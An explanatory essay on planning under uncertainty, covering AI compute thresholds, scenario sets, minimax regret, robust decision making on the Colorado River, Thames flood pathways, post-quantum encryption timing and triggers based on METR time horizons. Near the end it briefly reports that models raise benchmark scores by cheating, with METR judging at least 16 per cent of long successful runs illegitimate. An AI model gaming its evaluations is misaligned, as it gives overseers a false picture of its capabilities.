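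Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the figure in the California law it had supported. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would burden only rivals.

Anthropic (2026) proposes combining the lower threshold with a test of the developer's size. The duties would apply only to companies that exceed 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The lower compute threshold covers efficient models, and the size test exempts small developers that the threshold would otherwise include.

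Some proposals rely only on a company's size. Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in spending on research or capital. Better algorithms do not directly weaken such a limit, and an auditor can check it from a company's accounts. But it does not measure what a company's models can do, and it exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed California's first bill, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

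A rule based on tested capability would track the actual concern most closely, and companies already use such tests as triggers in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic suggests in its proposal that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But a finished model may already be in use inside the company, or open to theft, before anyone tests it. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of available models to test. Compute is still useful for making that choice, especially if regulators set the compute threshold low and treat crossing it only as a reason to look further.

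In June 2026 the EU threshold was still 10²⁵. If the European Commission had followed the 2025 advice and raised it to 10²⁶, most of that year's Claude models would no longer have been covered automatically, and officials would have had to designate the worrying ones individually. Erben and colleagues had warned that such advice could quickly become outdated, writing that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

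## How can a plan be tested when nobody agrees on the odds?

A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know whether the rule will still work if developers find ways to train dangerous models with far less compute. Nobody agrees on how likely that is, but the regulator still has to set the threshold. Planners can identify the assumptions a plan depends on, test it against a few contrasting futures, or run it through thousands of simulated ones. These methods require less agreement about odds than forecasting does, but they still involve judgements of likelihood, which are often unstated.

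### Starting from the plan's own assumptions

Assumption-based planning, the method in Dewar's handbook, starts from an existing plan. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, looking especially at statements that something will happen. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes were it false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false while the plan is in force. The planner deals first with assumptions that are both.

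The EU's compute threshold rests on several assumptions. One is that developers can calculate how much computation they have used. The rule would fail without this assumption, but the assumption is hardly vulnerable, since developers know what hardware they ran and for how long. Another is that officials will be able to examine all the models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggested that this assumption is vulnerable, but the Commission could hire more staff or raise the threshold. The assumption that the most dangerous models take the most computation to train deserves most of the attention, because it is both load-bearing and vulnerable.

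The planner then adds signposts, shaping actions and hedges. A *signpost* is an observable fact that shows whether the assumption still holds. Officials could track the test scores of the best model below the threshold. If it overtook the typical model above the threshold, they would know that the assumption had failed. A *shaping action* makes the assumption less likely to fail. Officials could add the computation used to train a teacher model to its student's total, so that the total would better reflect what the student can do. A *hedge* prepares for failure, as the British radar stations did. The EU's power to designate smaller models is already a hedge.

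None of this requires a numerical probability. But the planner still has to judge which events are plausible, because accepting every imaginable event makes the list too long to use. The method also considers assumptions one at a time, whereas Georgia Power's assumptions about demand, tenders and coal closures failed together. Planners need descriptions of whole futures to see how changes combine.

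### Choosing five futures out of 32

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contains five such descriptions. GO-Science wrote them in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. With advice from more than 70 experts, it chose five factors that were important and hard to predict: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030, which can combine in 32 (2⁵) ways.

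The team next compared the outcomes in pairs and removed combinations that made no sense. If the experts had decided, for example, that people could not be using AI everywhere when its capabilities had barely improved, they would have eliminated eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The team wrote up each of the five as a story with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

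| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. The team left out largely favourable futures because it wanted policymakers to have problems to solve. For the same reason, it assumed that the British government would take no new action.

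By 2026 the original five scenarios were becoming outdated. In March 2024 the best models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026 they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Investment and use had also grown quickly, and relations between the major powers had changed. In June GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the original scenarios with five new ones, sorted by how fast AI has progressed.

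| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Take-Off |

The team kept its original factors but made job losses a separate, sixth factor, because peer reviewers had noted that the old factor for use combined how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. The team also raised the bottom of the capability scale. A score of 1 now describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so even the slow scenarios involve considerable progress. To balance risks with opportunities, the team added an entirely new scenario, Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and people still oversee most tasks.

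GO-Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. But choosing the scenarios still involves probabilities, because a future missing from the list gets no weight. In the fastest of the five scenarios, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks there is about an even chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A department could test its policy against all five scenarios without considering the possibility that such AI arrives that early.

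The Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the list further. It assumed high AI capability, keeping Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropping the two slow scenarios. Officials then extended the remaining scenarios further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector about whether they were credible. They reasoned that advanced AI would exist anyway, so the useful question was how well the health system could deploy it and benefit from it. They may be right, but these scenarios don't test what would happen if the health system trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans, and the AI then performed worse than expected.

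Scenario sets can also have gaps because of how they combine factors. GO-Science acknowledges that its 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, and that very capable AI might instead meet legal or cultural resistance. Its 2023 set included a future with the highest capability and low use, but the 2026 set doesn't.

A different team can start from other factors and get different futures. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, uses two main variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. It has five scenarios, each with two endings. In one of them, Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which did not happen. Events can make a scenario out of date while people are still planning with it, even though a scenario is not a prediction.

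Drawing up a list of futures is easier than agreeing on their odds. Someone who gives take-off a 5 per cent chance and someone who gives it 50 per cent can both accept that it belongs on the list. They then need a way to compare plans that shows how much the result depends on including take-off.

### Comparing plans by regret

Suppose a health service is deciding how to use AI over the next ten years. Under a *continuation plan*, it signs long contracts for the tools it expects on the default trajectory and reorganises its hospitals around them. Under a *take-off plan*, it spends heavily now on its own computers, protected backup systems and retraining. Under a *staged plan*, it signs short contracts, keeps its manual procedures working and expands a step at a time. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

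| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 4 (1) | 10 (0) | −20 (26) | 26 |
| Take-off | −6 (11) | 3 (7) | 6 (0) | 11 |
| Staged | 5 (0) | 8 (2) | 0 (6) | 6 |

A plan's regret in each column is the best result in that column minus the plan's own result. If progress takes off, the best result is 6 and the continuation plan's result is −20, so its regret is 6 − (−20) = 26. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same rule to climate policy and describes the thinking behind it as asking "what happens if we are wrong?"

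An older rule, maximin, is to choose the plan with the best worst case, but it can be too cautious. Suppose the health service could also do almost nothing and get 1 in every future. Under maximin, the service would choose this, because 1 is better than the staged plan's worst result of 0, even though it would give up 7 if progress continued. Under minimax regret, it would still choose the staged plan, because the largest regret from doing almost nothing is 9. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, likewise finds maximin often too conservative.

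Probabilities are still useful after this comparison. Say that progress has a 20 per cent chance of slowing and a chance *q* of taking off, which leaves 0.8 − *q* for continuing. The average results are:

- Continuation plan: 0.2 × 4 + (0.8 − *q*) × 10 − 20*q* = 8.8 − 30*q*
- Staged plan: 0.2 × 5 + (0.8 − *q*) × 8 + 0*q* = 7.4 − 8*q*

The continuation plan does better only if 22*q* is less than 1.4, that is, if the chance of take-off is below about 6 per cent. The same calculation for the take-off plan gives 1.2 + 3*q*, so that plan is the best of the three only if the chance of take-off is above about 56 per cent. The staged plan is best for any estimate between 6 and 56 per cent, so people who disagree widely about AI can still choose the same plan.

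The 20 per cent figure has a limited effect on the comparison. Even if there were no chance of progress slowing, the continuation plan would beat the staged plan only if the chance of take-off were below about 9 per cent. A higher chance of slowing lowers that limit.

The table also shows that the best plan can depend on which futures are listed. If the planners leave out take-off, the continuation plan's largest regret falls to 1 and it becomes the best choice. If they leave out the slow future instead, as the health department did, the staged plan is still best, but only narrowly, with a largest regret of 6 compared with 7 for the take-off plan. Planners should repeat the comparison with each future removed. If removing one changes the best plan, they should focus their debate on how plausible that future is.

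Adding a bad option can also reverse the order of two others. Imagine a crash programme that yields −30 if progress slows, −10 if it continues and 20 if it takes off. Its largest regret is 35, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best available result under take-off from 6 to 20. The staged plan's largest regret then rises from 6 to 20, while the take-off plan's rises only from 11 to 14, so the take-off plan now ranks first.

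This is a real defect, but planners can limit it by leaving out options that nobody could carry out or afford, and by comparing plans in pairs. If the chance of slowing is 20 per cent, the staged plan does better on average than the take-off plan whenever the chance of take-off is below 56 per cent, regardless of which other plans are on the list.

Another way around this is to set a minimum result and accept any plan that reaches it in every future. With a minimum of 0, the staged plan passes and the other two plans in the table fail, whether or not the crash programme is on the list. Doing almost nothing would also pass, so this rule may leave more than one acceptable plan. Somebody also has to choose the minimum. If it were 1, the staged plan would fail and only doing almost nothing would pass.

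### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Three futures are few enough to work through by hand. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, a computer works through thousands. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as running the analysis backward, from a plan to the futures in which it fails. The procedure has five steps:

1. Analysts and the people affected agree on the goals, the candidate plans, the uncertain factors and a computer model that connects them.
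2. The analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors.
3. They use a search program to find simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Everyone compares the plans' costs, benefits and weak points.
5. They revise the plans to deal with the worst failures, add futures they had missed, and run the simulations again.

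The search in step 3 needs two measures, *coverage* and *density*. In an invented example, a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The description "low rainfall and fast population growth" fits 180 runs, and the plan fails in 150 of them. The description's coverage is 75 per cent, because it fits 150 of the 200 failures. Its density is 83 per cent, because 150 of the 180 runs it fits are failures. A looser description would usually have higher coverage but lower density.

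The search therefore produces scenarios at the end of the work, and they describe futures in which one particular plan would run into trouble. GO-Science, by contrast, wrote general scenarios for every department to use.

One of the most extensive applications was a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. Agreements promise 15 million acre-feet of its water a year to seven states and 1.5 million to Mexico (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether it could meet demand over the next 50 years. Planners had traditionally relied on records of past flows, but climate research suggested that the future could be much drier.

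With help from RAND, the analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, producing 23,508 futures. The Bureau's model simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

Existing management missed its goals in many of these futures. The search showed that the three downstream states would be in trouble if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions were in the historical record, so the states were vulnerable to a repeat of the past as well as to climate change.

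The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In each simulation, the model added measures one by one as reservoirs and river flows fell, a simple kind of adaptation pathway. When supplies declined, the two packages that most emphasized reliability led to the fewest years with Lake Mead critically low, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package focused more on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

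In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared the regret from several versions of these plans. Regret was high in dry futures if nothing changed and in wet futures if everything was built. Plans that added measures when needed did better across the range, though none was best in every future. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river was about 30 per cent or more, the states would probably need measures beyond the study's full menu, such as water markets and new technologies. The states didn't have to agree on that chance before the study began, and afterwards they could focus their debate on whether it reached that threshold.

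The states then developed the measures with the least regret, but they still could not agree on how to share cuts. In January 2026 the Bureau published five options for managing the river once the existing rules expired at the end of the year. It again used methods for deep uncertainty because, according to its *P26 DEIS Appendix E*, scientists do not agree on how likely different future flows are. The Bureau's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the analysts examined how well each option met its goals over a broad range of flows, and which flows would probably make it fail. For the final version they simulated each option with 400 sequences of streamflow, according to RiverWare (2026), the website of the modelling software.

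Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts complained that the flow estimates made too little allowance for climate change and that the cuts in some scenarios were too small. The disagreement had shifted from the odds to which futures to simulate.

That choice can affect the result even when all sides accept the model. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines another planning problem in the same river basin, where hundreds of people hold water rights. It notes that analysts who claim to favour no particular future still have to choose a range for each uncertain factor, and often assume the factors vary independently. These assumptions can change which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

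Users of robust decision making commonly look for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this approach seems sensible only because people unknowingly treat the range as a set of probabilities. A plan that succeeds in 9,000 of 10,000 simulations sounds 90 per cent safe, but the analysts could have lowered that figure by generating more futures in which it fails. Mogensen and Thorstad also question whether planners should settle for an acceptable result when they could look for the best plan by some standard that takes robustness into account.

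The count of successes is a poor guide, and planners would do better to rely on the conditions under which a plan fails. If the model is right that the downstream states are in trouble when the river averages less than 15 million acre-feet and has a long drought, adding a thousand wet futures to the test will not change that. People will still have to argue about how likely those conditions are.

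### Applying the method to AI

At least one researcher has applied robust decision making to AI policy. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used an economic model to test automation policies in thousands of possible futures. Sytsma wanted to see how governments could keep the economy growing without making wealth much more unequal, given that competition between the United States and China may spread AI before governments have worked out a policy.

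Others have used the same idea with fewer simulations or none. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a working paper of July 2026, examines American public finances in several long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. It concludes that policies that hold up in different scenarios would be especially valuable. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for choosing which emergency capabilities a government should build. According to the paper, governments already know how to match capabilities to scenarios, so for AI they need only a broad, representative set of scenarios. Choosing that set seems harder than the paper suggests, given the trouble over which futures to include in Britain and on the Colorado.

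AI planners also lack anything like the Bureau's model of the river. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models of AI progress, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Estimates of some quantities in these models, such as the computing power of the human brain, differ by many powers of ten. An economic model like Sytsma's also gives little information about whether people will keep control of advanced AI, and running a model thousands of times does not make up for important factors it leaves out.

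Experience with these methods is limited outside a few fields. In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) found 28 guides and 16 software tools, but the guides tended to focus on water management and the tools had persistent trouble with large problems. They write that decision makers have been slow to adopt these methods.

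Robust decision making needs a model good enough to show how a plan might fail, even if it predicts poorly. The lack of a trusted model is still a serious limit, but where experts have several rival models, analysts can treat the choice between them as another uncertainty. The climate study that used minimax regret did this with models of the economy and the climate. It averaged over the uncertain numbers within each model, for which it had probabilities, and used regret to compare policies across models, for which it had none. In that study, guarding against a wrong model led to faster cuts in emissions.

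Climate technology policy is closer to AI than river management is, because the speed of innovation is unknown. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) uses robust decision making to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. In earlier work, Molina-Perez tested seven policies against combinations of 12 possible climate responses and 300 sets of assumptions about technology. No policy did well in every combination, and in most of the futures where poorer countries were slow to adopt clean technology, none could meet the climate target at an acceptable cost. The test showed that the speed of adoption mattered without requiring anyone to trust the model's forecasts.

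For AI, the parts best suited to simulation are probably those that already have working models, such as electricity demand and tax revenue. For the rest, planners can write down their best guesses in a table like the health service's and see which ones affect the choice. The continuation plan's loss of 20 under take-off looks like the most doubtful number in that table, but it hardly affects the choice, because the plan's largest regret is greater than the staged plan's as long as it loses anything at all in that future.

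The staged plan's result under take-off matters much more. Its value of zero assumes the health service can change course fast enough to avoid a loss. If the service reacts too slowly and loses more than 5, the staged plan's largest regret rises above 11, and the take-off plan becomes the better choice.

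## How can a plan change course in time?

In the health service example, the staged plan did better than the alternatives only if the service could change course fast enough once AI took off. Planners who rely on switching must estimate in advance when each measure will stop working and how long the next will take to put in place. London's flood planners, who have used this approach since 2012, have had at least as much trouble with the second estimate as with the first.

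### Mapping which measures can follow which

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a planning method developed for Dutch water management. Planners first define success, for example no floods and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They then find the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet that standard, called its *adaptation tipping point*. The date of the tipping point depends on the scenario, since a dike meets the standard for longer if the sea rises slowly. A rough range is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

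The planners draw the results as a diagram that resembles a metro map. Each line is a measure, the end of a line marks that measure's tipping point, and interchanges show which other measures can take over. In an example from the paper, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D would work for the whole century in every scenario. B would fail within about five years. C would last the century except in one scenario, in which the planners would have to switch to one of the others. If C is much cheaper than A and D, it may be the best choice, provided that the planners can recognise that scenario in time to switch.

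The map also shows when one choice rules out another. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, stores fresh water for dry summers and drains into the sea by gravity. As the sea rises, the Dutch can either let the lake rise too and build higher dikes, or install large pumps and keep the lake at its present level. Choosing the pumps means they can't store more water by raising the lake, so a decision about floods also limits their options for droughts.

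To know when to switch, the planners monitor signposts, as in assumption-based planning, and set a *trigger* for each, the value at which they begin a prepared action. The trigger has to come before the tipping point, when the old measure fails, because otherwise they will have no protection until the new one is ready.

### London's plan for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, works with several smaller barriers and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments to protect 1.42 million people from storm tides. When the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, planned for the rest of the century, its central estimate was a rise of 90 centimetres in extreme water levels by 2100. Its first guess at a worst case was a rise of 4.2 metres, which scientists later cut to 2.7.

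The planners didn't choose one of these figures to build for. They worked out how much of a rise each measure could handle and arranged the measures into routes. On one route, the steps were roughly these:

| Rise in water level | What the Environment Agency would do |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the Barrier's gates further than usual so they hold back higher water, and restore high walls upstream |
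| 80–90 cm | Improve the Barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |
| More than about 2.3 m | Leave this route; at 4.2 m, build a permanent dam with locks for ships |

The routes would diverge only after the water had risen more than 50 centimetres, so nobody had to choose between them in 2012. The agency fixed the heights that the defences must reach at each stage but left the dates open. It checks ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten years.

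The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring report for the first full review, found that the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest of the official British projections. This is cautious compared with a recent study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, reported in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), which projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. The study's worst case, however, is a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300.

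The review changed two important dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also decided to choose the Barrier's successor by 2040 instead of 2050, to allow enough time for planning and approval. It still expects to need the successor in 2070, so the estimated lead time had grown from 20 years to 30. For the downstream walls, the agency raised the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

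The 2040 date may also be too late. In August 2026, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials said the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because heavy use had worn it out faster than expected and left too little time for repairs. If a replacement takes 30 years, the agency would have to choose one by 2030 to have it working in 2060, and should have chosen one by 2020 to have it working in 2050. With the original lead time of 20 years, those deadlines would be 2040 and 2030.

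The officials' dates are weak evidence because the officials are anonymous, and the agency has not adopted them. But an interviewee in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* also expects the Barrier to last only until 2050 or 2060, and only if the agency uses it less, forecasts tides more accurately and raises walls in London. The agency does plan to stop closing it for small river floods from 2035. It will also reassess all the options by 2030. On the officials' dates, a 30-year project would have to start by then to be ready by 2060.

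### How early a trigger has to be

*Lead time* is the time from when a signpost reaches its trigger until the prepared measure works. It includes the time people take to notice the reading, decide what to do and build the measure. The signpost has to reach its trigger at least one lead time before the old measure fails.

When a signpost rises at a steady rate, the gap between the trigger and the tipping point is the rate multiplied by the lead time. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 11 centimetres over a 30-year lead time, so Londoners would have to choose a new barrier while the water was still 11 centimetres below the old one's limit. To reach the agency's planning figure of 1.15 metres by 2100, the sea would have to rise by an average of about 13 millimetres a year from 2018. At that rate the gap would be about 38 centimetres, and a trigger based on the observed rate would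 come many years too late.

Just noticing a change and deciding how to respond can take years. The sea-level data in London's first full review ended in 2018, but the agency published its findings in February 2021 and the revised plan in April 2023. A five-year delay is acceptable when the sea rises by a few centimetres in that time, but many technologies change much faster.

### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

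Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. No such machine exists yet, but a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has one. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a rule about timing, which Encryption Consulting gives as X + Y > Z. X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and Z is how many years remain until a code-breaking machine exists. If the inequality holds, the organisation is already too late to protect all its data.

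The organisation keeps sending messages with the old encryption until year Y, and the last of them must stay secret until year X + Y. If the machine arrives before then, someone who recorded those messages can read them while they still need to be secret.

Hurrying can still help when a plan is "too late". Suppose data must stay secret for five years, the replacement takes seven, and the machine arrives in ten. Messages sent from year five to year seven are at risk, and finishing the replacement in five years would protect them all. If the data must stay secret for 12 years, every message sent before the replacement is finished is at risk. Finishing sooner then reduces the number of exposed messages but cannot protect those already sent. Digital signatures, which show who sent a message or wrote a program, are easier to protect in time. A forger generally needs the machine while people still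 trust the old signatures, so the organisation only has to finish before the machine exists.

Nobody knows Z, but planners can use a range of estimates. Arqit's *Two clocks* cites a survey of 26 experts by Mosca and Marco Piani, published in March 2026, in which the averaged probability of a code-breaking machine was 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen. *Why your encrypted data from 2019 is already compromised* puts the time a typical company needs to replace its encryption at five to ten years. If a company's data must stay secret for five years and replacing its encryption takes five, X + Y is ten, so it has a 28 to 49 per cent chance of being too late. If the replacement takes ten years, the chance is 51 to 70 per cent. The company can reduce this risk by starting now and working faster.

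Official deadlines vary as much as the forecasts. CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) reports that from January 2027, buyers of equipment for American national security systems will need a documented exception if it relies on the older methods. EFF's *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) reports that Google moved its own readiness deadline to 2029 after two new papers described a big advance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the machine in the 2030s or later, and The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* reports regulators' deadlines as late as 2035.

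Whizcore's *Why 2030 is not the safe deadline* considers an organisation that starts in mid-2026. It would need a year to find everywhere it uses the old encryption and five more to replace it, so it would finish in 2032. NIST, the American standards body, plans to deprecate RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method, two years before that. On the same schedule, an organisation that starts in January 2027 would finish three years after Google's date, the end of 2029.

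Some of these figures come from companies that sell help with the change and so profit from alarm. But nearly all the organisations agree that work should start now, though they disagree about the date. A demonstration would be a poor trigger for that work because it would come at the tipping point, or later if the first country to build the machine kept it secret.

### When the signpost doubles every three months

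By METR's measure, AI has progressed much faster than any of this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete. At a 50 per cent success rate, the best model's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months on average.

A trigger for something that grows like this has to be a fraction of the level it guards against. With lead time *L* and doubling time *D*:

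trigger = limit ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*)

With a lead time (*L*) of 18 months and a doubling time (*D*) of three months, there are *L*/*D* = 6 doublings during the lead time. The trigger must be 1/64 of the limit, because 2⁶ is 64.

Suppose a government wants a new safeguard in place before AI can complete a month-long software project, about 160 working hours, half the time. If the safeguard takes 18 months to set up, officials must begin when the best model can do two-and-a-half-hour tasks at that success rate. METR measured GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so officials would have had to start around then, when a month-long project was still about 70 times too long for the best model. If they had waited for the 12-hour result of February 2026, they would have had less than a year left on the same trend and finished about seven months late.

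The trigger for changing course depends heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

| Doubling time | Trigger for a 6-month lead time | Trigger for an 18-month lead time | Trigger for a 36-month lead time |
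|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1/1.8 of the limit | 1/6 | 1/35 |
| 3.6 months | 1/3.2 | 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| 3 months | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

Officials with an 18-month lead time might assume that the horizon doubles every seven months and set the trigger at one-sixth of the limit. If the horizon actually doubles every three months, they will have less than eight months after the trigger and will finish about ten months late. With a three-year lead time, the trigger would have to be so far below the limit that it would hardly serve as a trigger, so in practice the officials would have to start now or find a quicker measure.

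The benchmark also has serious limits. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the range around the 12-hour figure as 5 to 61 hours. At a doubling every three months, the top of that range is about 11 months of progress beyond the bottom. The horizon at 80 per cent success was only about an hour and a half. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. So the 50 per cent benchmark could show when AI reaches the two-and-a-half-hour trigger in the example, but it cannot directly show when AI reaches the 160-hour limit. METR also lists some later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that it has not measured.

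The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. An official worried about another kind of work would need a different signpost. The formula would still apply, but the doubling time might differ.

### False alarms, gamed signposts and the power to act

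The earlier a trigger is, the more often people will act on something that never happens. The agency that runs the Thames Barrier, for example, wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. It closed the gates 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but there were only eight years up to 2020 in which it closed them more than five times, and there was still no statistically significant upward trend. A rule based on a single year's closures would have started a multibillion-pound project because of one stormy winter.

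The usual way to reduce false alarms is to average readings over several years. The agency can wait that long because the sea rises slowly. But if AI's horizon doubles every three months, it will be four times as long after officials have waited six months to confirm a reading. They can reduce false alarms with less delay by measuring more often or by checking several signposts together.

Officials can also split the response into stages. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months needed for the safeguard go on drafting rules, recruiting staff and obtaining legal powers, and six on putting it into operation. Doing the first stage in advance cuts the remaining lead time to six months and raises the trigger from one sixty-fourth of the limit to a quarter, or from two and a half hours to 40. Officials can then decide whether to start the expensive second stage with much better evidence, and a false alarm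 at the first stage wastes only some paperwork and salaries. METR's measure of the horizon at 50 per cent success is unreliable at 40 hours, but the horizon at 80 per cent success is roughly four to ten times shorter, so officials could watch for that to reach 4 to 10 hours.

Unlike sea level, AI capability may be measured differently depending on how the people and systems being tested behave. A developer that would face new duties above a certain score has a reason to test its model without the best tools, much as it might train a model just below a compute threshold. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating, but this takes time. A measurement normally takes at least one or two weeks,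 and METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public. An official who relies on the published figure may therefore learn of a capability some time after the developer does.

A clear trigger achieves little unless someone has the power and money to respond. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the fixed defences along the Thames, or 39 per cent by length. The rest belong to other organisations and landowners. In London, an act of 1879 lets the agency repair a neglected wall and bill the owner, but elsewhere on the estuary it has no express power to force owners to do the work. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion. The triggers that AI companies and legislators have adopted also depend on someone who can act against the wishes of those who will lose by it.

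### Paying to keep options open

Until the Environment Agency chooses the Thames Barrier's successor, it needs rights to land for every option. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven, including two possible sites downstream and four marshes that could store flood water. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, and if developers build on a site, the agency may lose that option long before 2040.

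Suppose, with invented figures, that reserving a site costs £20 million, and that losing a site the agency later wants would add £200 million to the project. Reserving it is worthwhile if the chance of wanting it is above 10 per cent. But the agency finds that four of its options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits, so using the second-best site might add much less. If it would add only £40 million, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent, and at most one of several competing sites can be that likely to be wanted.

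Keeping an option open is therefore worth most when the alternatives differ greatly and planners expect to learn which is better before they have to choose. The London options look similar under current projections but might differ greatly if the sea rose much faster. That is a reason to keep paying for the land, but only if the agency would learn of the faster rise in time to act. If the officials quoted in August are right about the Barrier's condition, the agency could spend the 2030s comparing several good sites and then have too few years to build on any of them.

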